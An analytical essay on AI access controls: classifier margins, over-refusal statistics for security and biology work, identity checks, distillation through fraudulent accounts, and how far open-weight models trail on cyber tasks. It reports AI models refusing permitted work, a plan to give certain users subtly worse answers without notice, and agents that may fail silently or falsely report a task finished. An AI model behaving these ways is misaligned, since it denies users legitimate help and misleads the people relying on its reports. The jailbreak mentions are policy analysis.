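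The margin is meant to catch more dangerous requests, just as a stricter cut-off on a fingerprint reader stops more strangers. It is also meant to limit the damage from jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that trick a model or its classifiers into allowing something they should block. Because the blocked requests nearest the cut-off are mostly harmless, a user who gets slightly past the classifier mostly reaches harmless material.

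Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in biology it blocked almost everything. The day after the release, asking "What is protein?" switched the conversation to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this choice by comparing it with holding the model back for weeks or months until the classifiers improved. A delay would have made lawyers and programmers wait too, without helping biologists, who could use the weaker model either way. The argument is good if those were the only two options, but only Anthropic is in a position to know how quickly it could have built a more precise classifier.

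The margin grew again within weeks. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to point out software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline. Before bringing it back on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

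By Anthropic's account, the technique was not very dangerous. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. The checks therefore interrupted programmers more often to stop something that an attacker could easily get elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's first program to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, had warned that this would happen. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that "routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defense".

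### How often Fable turns away harmless work

Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5 percent of sessions averages over all users, including the many who never mention security or biology, and it also counts correct blocks. It therefore doesn't measure how often Fable turned away honest people who work in those fields.

Independent testers give a better idea, because they send the model standard test questions and mean no harm. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5 passed about 8 percent of its tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8, mostly science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports a rate of about 35 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long computer tasks. It also reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

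Three months later, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) still found frequent refusals in both fields:

| Tester | Model and date | Test | Share of tasks the safeguards interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Fable 5, June | Ten general tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5, June | Long computer tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Fable 5, June | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
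| Vals AI | Fable 5.1, September | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 23 of 267, or 9% |
| Vals AI | Fable 5.1, September | SRE Bench | 195 of 262, or 74% |

SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Fable 5.1 scored 22.90 percent on SRE Bench when Vals AI counted answers completed with help from weaker models, and 10.69 percent when it counted every task that needed this help as a failure. These scores work out to 28 successes in the 67 tasks that Fable did alone (42 percent) and 32 in the 195 where a weaker model stepped in (16 percent). The interrupted tasks may have been harder, so the safeguards may not account for the whole gap. But users seem to lose something when the weaker model takes over, even though they still get an answer.

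Security researchers complained as soon as Fable 5 came out. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that the model refused even to read a blog post if the subject was related to security. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, said that asking the model to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards, although secure coding is the first item on Anthropic's list of benign uses. Two authors at SANS, a security training organization, found that even tiny security questions triggered a switch, as did some questions unrelated to security.

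These are anecdotes, and people are more likely to post about a refusal than about a request that went through. But the test results suggest the complaints were fair, at least for people who work in security.

Anthropic has since made some of the safeguards more precise. In August it rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from, retrained the classifier and reported about 85 percent fewer biology-related switches. Questions about symptoms and lab results now usually get through, but those about virology, toxicology and drug design often don't. Anthropic says Fable is still not usable for professional biology research.

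For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* still tells users to expect high fallback rates, even for routine work. It also describes some side effects:

- The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's own question was harmless.
- After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. If she does, the original request may trigger another switch.
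- Developers who use Claude in their own software have to set up the switch themselves. Otherwise a blocked request simply stops.
- Some blocked requests cost money. Anthropic charges for those in biology, for example, to make it harder to attack the safeguards by sending huge numbers of requests. It doesn't charge for a cybersecurity request that it blocks before the model has answered.

Anthropic also planned to have Fable 5 give subtly worse answers, without notice, to people who seemed to be developing their own advanced AI models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and a day after the launch Anthropic agreed to switch these users openly to Opus 4.8 instead. Users who know that a classifier has stopped them can rephrase the question or use another company's model, but they may rely on a bad answer if they don't know it is bad.

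Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had expected to block some harmless requests at first and was working on improvements.

### Telling the model that you are authorized

Explaining that you have permission made a wrongful refusal more likely in a study by Campbell, Kale and colleagues, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026). The study used 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which American college students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The three models studied refused 12.2 percent of the requests, including cases where they gave vague answers that avoided useful detail.

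The models never refused to analyze logs, but they refused 34 percent of requests to analyze malicious software and 44 percent of requests for help securing a system's settings. When students said they were on the defending team or otherwise authorized, the refusal rate was 21.8 percent, compared with 11.6 percent when they did not. Removing these statements from those requests reduced the rate to 13.7 percent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers make them too.

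Requests that mentioned authorization and also contained a word like "exploit" were refused most often, half the time. Judging from the published percentages, there seem to have been only about ten of these, so the figure means little. The wider finding about authorization rests on roughly 140 requests, which is still a small sample.

The models date from 2024, and companies now rely much more on separate classifiers, so the rates don't describe current products. But an attacker can still type "I am authorized" as easily as a defender can. A passport or company registration is harder to fake, which is the main argument for checking identity rather than taking the user's word.

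### Why most blocks can be mistakes

If nearly all requests are legitimate, most of the requests that even a good classifier blocks will be legitimate too. Suppose customers send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the rest will block 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones.

- It blocks 990 malicious requests and misses 10.
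- It blocks 5 percent of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 49,950.
- It blocks 50,940 requests in total, and 98 percent of these blocks are mistakes.

The share of mistakes is high because malicious requests are rare. If 100,000 of the million requests were malicious, the same classifier would block 99,000 of them and 45,000 harmless ones, so only 31 percent of its blocks would be mistakes.

Now suppose the company verifies some users and exempts them from the classifier, and that these users send 80 percent of the harmless requests. The classifier then screens only 199,800 harmless requests and wrongly blocks 9,990 of them. If no malicious user passes verification, the exemption prevents 39,960 wrongful blocks without letting any more attacks through.

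Some malicious users probably will pass, though, either by lying about their work or by taking over a verified account. The classifier no longer checks any of their requests:

| | Harmless requests blocked | Malicious requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody verified | 49,950 | 10 |
| Verified users exempt, none of them malicious | 9,990 | 10 |
| Verified users send 1% of malicious requests | 9,990 | 20 |
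| Verified users send 10% of malicious requests | 9,990 | 109 |

If verified users send just 1 percent of the malicious requests, the number that get through doubles. If they send 10 percent, it is eleven times as high. Assuming each wrongful block wastes ten minutes, the exemption saves users 6,660 hours. In the last row, that is about 67 hours for every extra malicious request the model answers. This trade might be worthwhile if the request is for help scanning a public website, but terrible if it is for help shutting down a power grid.

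This is a reason to have several tiers and to keep some safeguards in all of them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If a company relaxes only the safeguards that mostly stop harmless work, a malicious user who gets verified gains less.

The benefit also depends on how many people get verified. If verified users send only 10 percent of the harmless requests, the classifier still wrongly blocks about 45,000. A classifier that wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless requests instead of 5 would reduce the mistakes to 9,990 without verifying anyone. Anthropic reports a larger improvement in biology, although it may have been easier to achieve because the original classifier blocked almost everything.

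### When the identity check goes wrong

Honest users can also lose access through a company's own mistake. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue access from the affected users. It apologized and said the error was its own, but those users still had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. It is unclear how many people this affected. The fault may have let in some people who should not have passed, in which case honest users lost access because OpenAI was correcting false acceptances.

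If OpenAI turns somebody down, its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it, so the applicant may not know whether the problem was her document, her location or something she can't fix. Anthropic lets people try several times and contact it through a form if every attempt fails. It says a better-lit photo or a different ID solves most problems.

The hardware key that OpenAI requires from individuals protects verified accounts from thieves, but it can also lock out honest users. Someone who loses every sign-in method and their recovery keys may lose the account permanently. OpenAI doesn't accept certain models of key. It also doesn't offer the required protection on employer-managed accounts, so employees with those accounts can't apply as individuals and depend on their company to do it.

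Researchers in regions where OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak are shut out of it entirely, though they can keep using ChatGPT.

Anthropic's delays add up for the owner of the penetration testing company because she can't ask for permission to serve clients until she has Red Team Access. Even if Anthropic meets its targets, she waits about three weeks for both approvals. Access to Mythos through a cloud provider's platform begins about five business days after approval.

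Even approved users are sometimes refused. Some blocks come from the classifier errors that Anthropic warns about, and others happen because an administrator hasn't assigned the access or a developer left out a setting. For example, an organization with Daybreak Red gets the same safeguards as everybody else if it doesn't name the program in its request to GPT-6.1 Terra.

### Handing over a passport

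Some people object to showing an ID to an AI company even if the check works perfectly. Anthropic introduced limited ID checks on Claude in April 2026. Under a new privacy policy it announced in June, the company may collect an image of a person's ID, a photo or video of her, and measurements of her face.

Users objected to both, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Some disliked the choice of Persona to run the checks because one of its investors is Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded. Founders Fund also invested in Anthropic and Biofire. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, had already answered the same complaint from users of the chat service Discord, saying that Thiel is not on Persona's board and has no role in its operations.

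The more practical worry is that someone will steal the documents. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that an intruder had accessed customer-support data through an outside contractor, possibly including photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Many of these users had sent them in to appeal a decision about their age. Persona was not the contractor. In February 2026 Discord announced age checks for users around the world, but the announcement caused so much anger that it postponed them within weeks. It also ended its trial of Persona.

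People can change a stolen password quickly and replace a stolen passport with some trouble, but they can't replace their face. Biofire keeps fingerprint and face data on the gun itself, so a thief would have to steal the guns one by one to get it. A company that checks IDs online may hold many people's documents in one place.

Anthropic replies that it doesn't copy the images from Persona's systems to its own or train its models on them, and that it shares them with nobody else unless the law requires it. Persona has to delete them when the retention period ends. Anthropic promises on the page that it uses the data only to confirm who someone is, but it also allows Persona to use the data to improve fraud prevention, which is a modest and probably useful exception.

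None of these promises would have prevented a theft like the one at Discord, because they limit only what Anthropic and Persona do with the data. Keeping the documents for a shorter time would help, because an intruder would find fewer of them to steal.

### Keeping what users type

Anthropic's 30-day records for its Mythos-class models also include what business customers type into Fable. Etay Maor, vice president of threat intelligence at the security company Cato Networks, told SC Media that organizations in regulated industries need to check whether this record-keeping complies with their legal obligations before they use the models. If hospital staff typed patients' details into Fable, for instance, Anthropic would keep a copy for 30 days.

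*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its official evaluation of Fable 5 because data retention would have left its secret questions on Anthropic's servers.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* suggested that the government might see the retained data. It noted that the 30-day retention period matches the period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government. But the order covers access to models, not to customers' requests, so the match is weak evidence.

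Anthropic uses the records to look for drawn-out attacks, find new jailbreaks and reduce false positives, so users who give up some privacy may get fewer wrongful refusals in return.

### Did users leave?

There are no public figures on how many people left Claude because of the ID checks. A summary of a Reddit thread, quoted by Biometric Update, described the community as "overwhelmingly against" the new policy. But an AI system wrote the summary, it covered only one thread, and people who don't mind a policy rarely post about it. Angry users may also stay, just as many drivers who hated the seat-belt interlock kept their cars.

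Some professionals moved to older models rather than to another company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SecurityWeek that he did complex offensive security work on Opus 4.6, which had no cybersecurity classifier. He remained an Anthropic customer but went without its best model. The SANS group looked for related tasks that Fable would still do.

There is better evidence that organizations are willing to comply. High demand is delaying Anthropic's Red Team reviews, so many companies must have decided that the paperwork was worth it. ArmorCode, a security company, got press coverage for being accepted into the program (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). A security company can attract clients by presenting its passing of Anthropic's check as a sign of quality. The dealers who offered the Armatix iP1, by contrast, backed out once gun owners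 heard about it.

Companies and individuals may feel differently about identity checks. A company submits its registration number, which is usually public, and gets a better tool for its staff. An individual who has to show her passport to keep planning meals with Claude gains nothing new. She can reasonably object to the check even if every security company is happy to apply.

### Who is left out

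Moussouris wrote in July 2026 that most of the organizations that need AI's help would never qualify for Mythos. Access has improved since then, because Anthropic opened its lowest tier to individuals in October and included Mythos in it. But particular tiers still exclude some honest people, such as teenagers learning security, freelance penetration testers, people whose only ID is on a phone, and new testing firms without recognized credentials. A company also can't yet get Anthropic's approval for a product in which customers type their own requests to the model.

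Each rule has a plausible purpose. A criminal can register a company in a day, so requiring small firms to have been registered for at least a year makes a fake company less convenient. But the rules also favor established firms. Suppose two testing firms compete for the same clients and only one has Mythos. That firm finds more flaws and wins more contracts, and its finished reports then count as evidence when it applies for other programs, so the firm without access falls further behind.

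This is the basis for the accusation that AI companies now choose the winners in cybersecurity. The accusation was strongest in the spring and summer of 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos to organizations it had invited and had no application process. The application process is fairer because its requirements are published, but Anthropic still writes the requirements, judges the evidence and can withdraw access at its own discretion.

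Some of the firms that apply for access sell scanning services similar to Claude Security, so Anthropic decides whether its own competitors get access. That doesn't show that it has ever turned down a rival for commercial reasons, and its partners include many security companies. But an outside body could more easily convince a rejected applicant that the decision was fair.

Anthropic answers the charge of exclusion by saying that Claude Security and its partners' products let other defenders benefit from Mythos. That may suit a rural hospital, but it helps a small security firm much less, because the firm's clients may buy the partner's product instead. Anthropic has also promised $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, though they have to be spent on Claude.

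### Lost time and immediate danger

Most of these harms are much smaller than the harm from a gun that doesn't fire. The gun owner has a second or two to act, nobody to appeal to and probably no other gun within reach. Someone whose request Fable refuses can still use Opus, rephrase the question, try another company's model or do the work herself. She usually loses minutes. An applicant who fails the identity check may lose weeks, but people in either situation are rarely in danger while they wait.

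This affects how many errors people can reasonably accept. The woman with the violent former partner should want a lock on her gun only if it adds fewer than 2 failures in 1,000. A programmer might well put up with an AI model that wrongly refuses 50 requests in 1,000 if it is much better than the alternatives at the other 950.

A break-in is the main exception. Suppose criminals are encrypting a hospital's files and a technician there asks Fable to analyze their software. Anthropic lists this as a benign use, so the classifier should allow it. If it doesn't, the technician can't wait two days for Defense Access. She would probably get an answer from Opus, which may be good enough. Verification helps only if the hospital applied for it before the attack.

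The risk may grow as companies leave more of this work to unsupervised AI agents. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused request, while an agent may fail without anyone noticing, or report that it has finished the job. If the hospital's developers have not set the agent up to switch to a weaker model, a blocked request stops it, and the technician may not find out until the morning. The patients whose records the criminals copied would suffer much of the harm, although they never chose the model or its safeguards.

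## What checking identity cannot prevent

Even an authenticator that never wrongly accepted or rejected anyone would not prevent all harm. An approved user may cause harm herself or give someone else access. Someone the check would refuse may instead get a gun or a model that has no check.

### Harm done by approved users

Guns killed 44,447 people in the United States in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.* A lock that recognizes its user could have prevented a death only if the person who fired was not an approved user:

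| Type of death | Number in 2024 | When a lock might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 27,593 | The person used somebody else's gun |
| Homicide | 15,364 | The killer used a stolen or borrowed gun |
| Involving law enforcement | 636 | Rarely |
| Accident | 450 | A child or visitor fired the gun |
| Undetermined | 404 | Sometimes |

Preventing accidents is the most obvious use for a lock, but accidents cause only about 1 percent of gun deaths, and in some of them the owner pulls the trigger. According to 2022 government data in *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, 41.6 percent of accidental gun deaths with known circumstances happened while someone was playing with the gun, 11.2 percent while someone was showing it to others, and 8.1 percent while someone was cleaning it. In the 2023 edition, about half of the victims had shot themselves, and about a third had been shot by someone else.

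Stevenson also expects locks to prevent many accidents during cleaning, because the gun would fire only if the owner held it correctly. That seems optimistic for a gun that unlocks whenever the owner's ring is near the grip, since the owner may well be wearing the ring while cleaning the gun.

The best-known estimate of preventable deaths comes from Jon Vernick and colleagues. In 2003 they took a sample of accidental and undetermined gun deaths from Maryland and Wisconsin and judged how many each of three safety devices would have prevented. They concluded that guns that fired only for authorized users would have prevented 37 percent. This is a judgment about past deaths in two states, so it can't show how often a real lock would fail or how owners would behave once they had one.

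If the same share held for the whole country in 2024, locks on every gun would have prevented about 316 of the 854 accidental and undetermined gun deaths. The prevented deaths would have been 0.7 percent of all gun deaths. The estimate is rough, partly because death certificates record some accidental shootings of children as homicides.

Children are the clearest case for a lock that checks identity. The US health department's *Analysis of unintentional firearm deaths among children and adolescents* covers victims up to age 17 between 2003 and 2021. Where investigators knew how the owner had kept the gun, it was loaded in 74 percent of cases and unlocked in 76 percent. According to the Harvard School of Public Health, when a young person dies in a gun accident, the shooter is usually another young person, often an older brother. An identity lock would stop the brother unless their father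 had enrolled him as a user, as he might if the brother were 17 and went shooting with him.

More young people die by gun suicide than in gun accidents. *Firearm Deaths among Youth in the United States, 2007–2016* reports that about 20,000 young Americans died by gunfire in that period, and that 32 percent of those deaths, or about 640 a year, were suicides. Guns kept at home played a central part in these suicides, and research that Stevenson cites suggests that suicidal teenagers who can't get a gun usually don't turn to another method. A lock on a parent's gun might therefore save many of them, but keeping the gun in a safe might too.

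Police officers account for very few of the deaths. Stevenson cites a 1996 report in which 16 percent of officers killed on duty were shot with a gun taken from them or a colleague, but the National Academy of Engineering later put the share at about 8 percent, or five officers a year.

These groups add up to about 960 deaths a year, or 2 percent of the 2024 total, even assuming that every young person who died by suicide used someone else's gun and that every lock worked. The estimate leaves out adults who killed themselves with another person's gun and killings with stolen guns, and it is unclear how many there are of either.

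LodeStar has claimed that smart guns could save 100,000 lives a decade, a quarter of all gun deaths. To save 10,000 people a year, the locks would have to prevent about 9,000 deaths outside the groups above. If these were all homicides, they would make up nearly three in five of the 2024 total. That is possible only if most killers use someone else's gun and could not easily find another.

AI companies face the same problem, because a passport doesn't show what a customer will do with the model. Checking identity mainly changes what happens after the company catches someone misusing it.

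Suppose it takes Anthropic 30 days on average to notice that a customer is using Claude for fraud, and that the customer can open a new anonymous account the day after a ban. He then has access for about 353 days of the year. If the ban applies to his passport as well as his account, he has access for 30 days, and the company can also give his name to the police, which may deter him from trying.

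Checking identity works best on people who have something to lose. The owner of the penetration testing company would lose her clients and perhaps face prosecution. A hacker who works for a foreign government may not care whether Anthropic knows his name. Ansari concluded that AI providers' current controls work only against users of low or medium capability.

The companies' own reports contain many cases of misuse. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a fraction of all the accounts it banned in that time. It found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. But the last of these bans came just before Anthropic introduced its ID checks on Claude, so these cases provide little evidence of how checked customers behave.

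Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including hacking, scams, surveillance, influence campaigns, and misuse in biology and weapons development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved the stronger Fable or Mythos class.

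The restrictions on Mythos may partly explain this, but for most of that period only invited organizations could use Mythos, and Fable did not come out until June. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it has noticed. The cases do show that people do a good deal of harm with models any customer can use, and a trusted-access program for the strongest models does nothing to prevent that.

### Access that users pass on

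In a straw purchase, a person who can pass the background check at a gun shop buys a gun for someone who can't. The dealer correctly identifies the buyer, and the gun still ends up with the person the dealer would have refused.

A lock would not help much when someone buys a gun for a criminal, because the buyer can enroll the criminal's fingerprint or hand over the ring along with the pistol. The lock would then let the criminal fire the gun and block everyone else.

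Locks are more useful against theft, because the owner isn't helping the burglar. But Stevenson points out that an owner who is afraid of misplacing the ring that unlocks her pistol may keep the two in the same drawer, where a burglar would get both. The protection also depends on how hard the lock is to defeat, and Plore defeated the iP1's with about $15 worth of parts.

Users of AI models can pass on access without handing over anything physical. A verified researcher may let a friend use her account, or a company may build a service on a model and resell it to people the developer has never checked. To a developer, a shared account can look much like one with a busy owner, so it is hard to know how common sharing is. OpenAI requires hardware keys, which make casual sharing awkward, and Anthropic requires separate approval for serving clients, partly to address resale. Neither measure would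 stop a user from sending the model's answers to somebody else.

Fraudulent sign-ups are better documented. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says they did this for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the companies were also getting around its regional restrictions.

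The figures come to about 670 exchanges per account. Many honest programmers send more than that, so few of the accounts would have stood out by volume alone.

An identity check on every account would have made this harder. If each extra identity cost $50, 24,000 of them would cost $1.2 million. A criminal working alone would give up, but a company developing its own advanced model could probably afford it, or could send more requests through fewer accounts at a greater risk of detection. Because identity checks make false acceptances more expensive, they help most against people with little money.

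Distillation also weakens the restrictions in a way that stealing a smart gun does not, because a company that copies some of Claude's abilities into its own model can publish that model for anyone to use. Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic accuses of distillation, went on to release one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Anthropic competes with these companies, though, and nobody outside them knows how much of their models' ability came from Claude.

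### Ordinary guns and open-weight models

Even if every new gun had a perfect lock, Americans would still own hundreds of millions of guns without one.

Suppose there are 300 million ordinary guns, 1 percent of all guns break or are scrapped every year, and a law puts a lock on each of the 15 million new guns sold annually. Ordinary guns would still make up about 65 percent of the total after 10 years and about 41 percent after 25. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones give a similar result. Criminals could keep buying ordinary guns for a long time, and their black-market price would have to rise a good deal before the locks made them scarce.

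Open-weight models are the nearest thing to ordinary guns, and users can often remove even the safeguards built into the model itself.

When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it tried tiered access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the model's files for two weeks and first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. After that, anyone could download the files. Z.ai had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the researchers' simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude in competition with GLM.

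The comparison with guns weakens as a model ages. A pistol from 1990 is about as dangerous today as when it was new, but a hacking model becomes less useful as defenders repair the flaws it can find. An old model will still work against computers that nobody updates.

### How far open-weight models trail

Criminals can use open-weight models, so how much identity checks prevent depends largely on how long these models take to match the restricted ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined this delay for hacking in its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also had them attack simulated company networks. Breaking into one of these networks completely takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

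On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In the simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute therefore estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It also found that a long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

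CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. It judged that the model roughly matched Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, on cyber tasks and GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, overall.

In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average in general ability, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject. It put the lag at four months for the first months of 2026. Barry found a longer lag in hacking for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its files in November. The most recent test, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), found that the two models performed equally well on three new simulated networks.

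| Source | Published | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | About 4 months |
| Barry, Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 4 to 5 months |

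These estimates could be wrong in either direction. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it seven or eight months rather than Epoch's four. But the UK institute thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Its simulated networks also had no defenders watching them, so models with equal scores there may not be equally successful against a well-defended company.

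The sources also disagree about when attackers got something as good as Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3 was comparable, which would make the lag four to five months. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 was only as good as the closed models of January or February. The institute's result for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that an open-weight model had caught up by November at the latest. So the invited partners probably had a head start of four to seven months.

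### What the time is worth

Criminals who can't get into a restricted tier have to wait until an open-weight model matches the restricted one. The tier therefore gives defenders a head start about as long as that wait, minus the time it takes them to get approved.

The partners that Anthropic invited to Project Glasswing in April had the full head start before open-weight models reached the level of Mythos Preview. Those it added in June had two months less. An independent researcher approved in October had at most a few weeks, although by then she could use a newer Mythos model that was again ahead of the open-weight models.

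Defenders made good use of early access. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after it got access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Some of those bugs had probably gone unfixed because nobody had time to look for them, so the pace may not last. But an attacker with the same model would have found many of the same bugs.

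Each time a company restricts a stronger model, its approved customers get another head start of a few months. Each head start is temporary, but they can stay ahead as long as they keep finding and repairing the flaws that each new model reveals.

Critics think the window is too short to be worth the trouble. Even after a company has repaired a flaw, millions of people may have to install the repair. *a year to fix security*, a September post on the personal blog jyn.dev, says the hard part that remains is getting the fixes deployed. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

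Repairs can even help attackers, because anyone can study a published fix to work out what was broken. Users are exposed until they install the fix, a period called the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. In similar tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. Anthropic's public models could also do this with their safeguards off, though less often.

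Z.ai objects to restricted access for another reason. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company thinks small security teams and open-source developers should have access to advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Tiered access delays attackers, but it also delays defenders who don't qualify.

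A simple example shows how much depends on the speed of installation. Suppose a software company finds a flaw in month 1 with a new model and publishes a fix in month 2. Attackers can exploit the flaw as soon as they have an equally good model. One hospital takes six months to install the fix, and another takes one. The table shows how many months each is exposed:

| | Everyone gets the model at once | Attackers get it five months later | Attackers get it five months later but can work from the published fix |
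|---|---|---|---|
| Fix installed after six months | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Fix installed after one month | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The tier helps both hospitals in every case, but if attackers can work from published fixes, the slow hospital is exposed for six of the eight months. Lengthening the lag from five months to seven would not help it, because the attackers have what they need in month 2. Installing the fix in one month instead of six would cut its exposure by five months.

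## Know-your-customer rules and government orders for AI

Banks must check all of their customers, while OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily check some of theirs. US officials have tried to extend parts of the banking model to AI, mostly through the companies that sell or rent out computing power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further and barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic ended up switching off both models for everyone.

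### How banks check their customers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are meant to make it harder to launder money or finance terrorism through a bank. Suppose a woman opens an account for her bakery. The bank has to do three things:

1. Identify the customer. The bank takes her name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and checks them against a passport or a database. It also finds out who owns the bakery.
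2. Assess the risk. A bakery that deposits its weekly takings is low-risk. If a company moves cash between countries for other people, the bank asks many more questions.
3. Monitor the account. The bakery usually deposits $8,000 a week. If it suddenly receives $400,000 from abroad and sends it on within hours, software flags the transfer and an employee looks into it. If she can't find an innocent explanation, the bank has to report it to the US Treasury.

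Regulators inspect banks and can fine those that skip these steps, and prosecutors can bring charges in serious cases. Because the rules apply to every bank, a customer who dislikes the questions can't avoid them by switching banks, so a careful bank loses few customers by asking.

Regulators can also extend the rules when other companies start doing similar work. In June 2026 five US agencies proposed customer identification rules for companies that issue stablecoins, according to RegAlert's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026). Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value in dollars. Every licensed issuer would have to meet the same minimum standards.

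Know-your-customer rules harm some honest customers. Suppose a bank earns $200 a year from a small charity that sends money to a war zone, but reviewing the charity's transfers costs $500. The bank does better by closing the account, even if it believes the charity is honest. The benefits of the rules are harder to see. The number of reports or fines is a poor measure of how much crime the rules prevent, because a launderer who gives up when the bank asks for his passport leaves no trace in the records, and one who pays somebody with a clean history to open the account may not leave one either.

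### Which parts AI companies copy

Trusted-access programs follow all three steps. The company identifies a customer by her passport or registration number, judges the risk from her credentials and the tier she applies for, and monitors her through records of her requests. Most ordinary users are only monitored, and a bank could not open even a basic account with monitoring alone.

After the events of June 2026, Anthropic also promised to tell the US government quickly about significant patterns of misuse, a little like a bank's duty to report. But nobody inspects Anthropic the way examiners inspect a bank, and no regulator fines it for approving the wrong person.

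The company may also learn less from identifying the account holder as AI systems do more work on their own. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who asks Claude to speed up his home internet. Claude starts 17 copies of itself and brings in agents that run on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the man's network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the connection.

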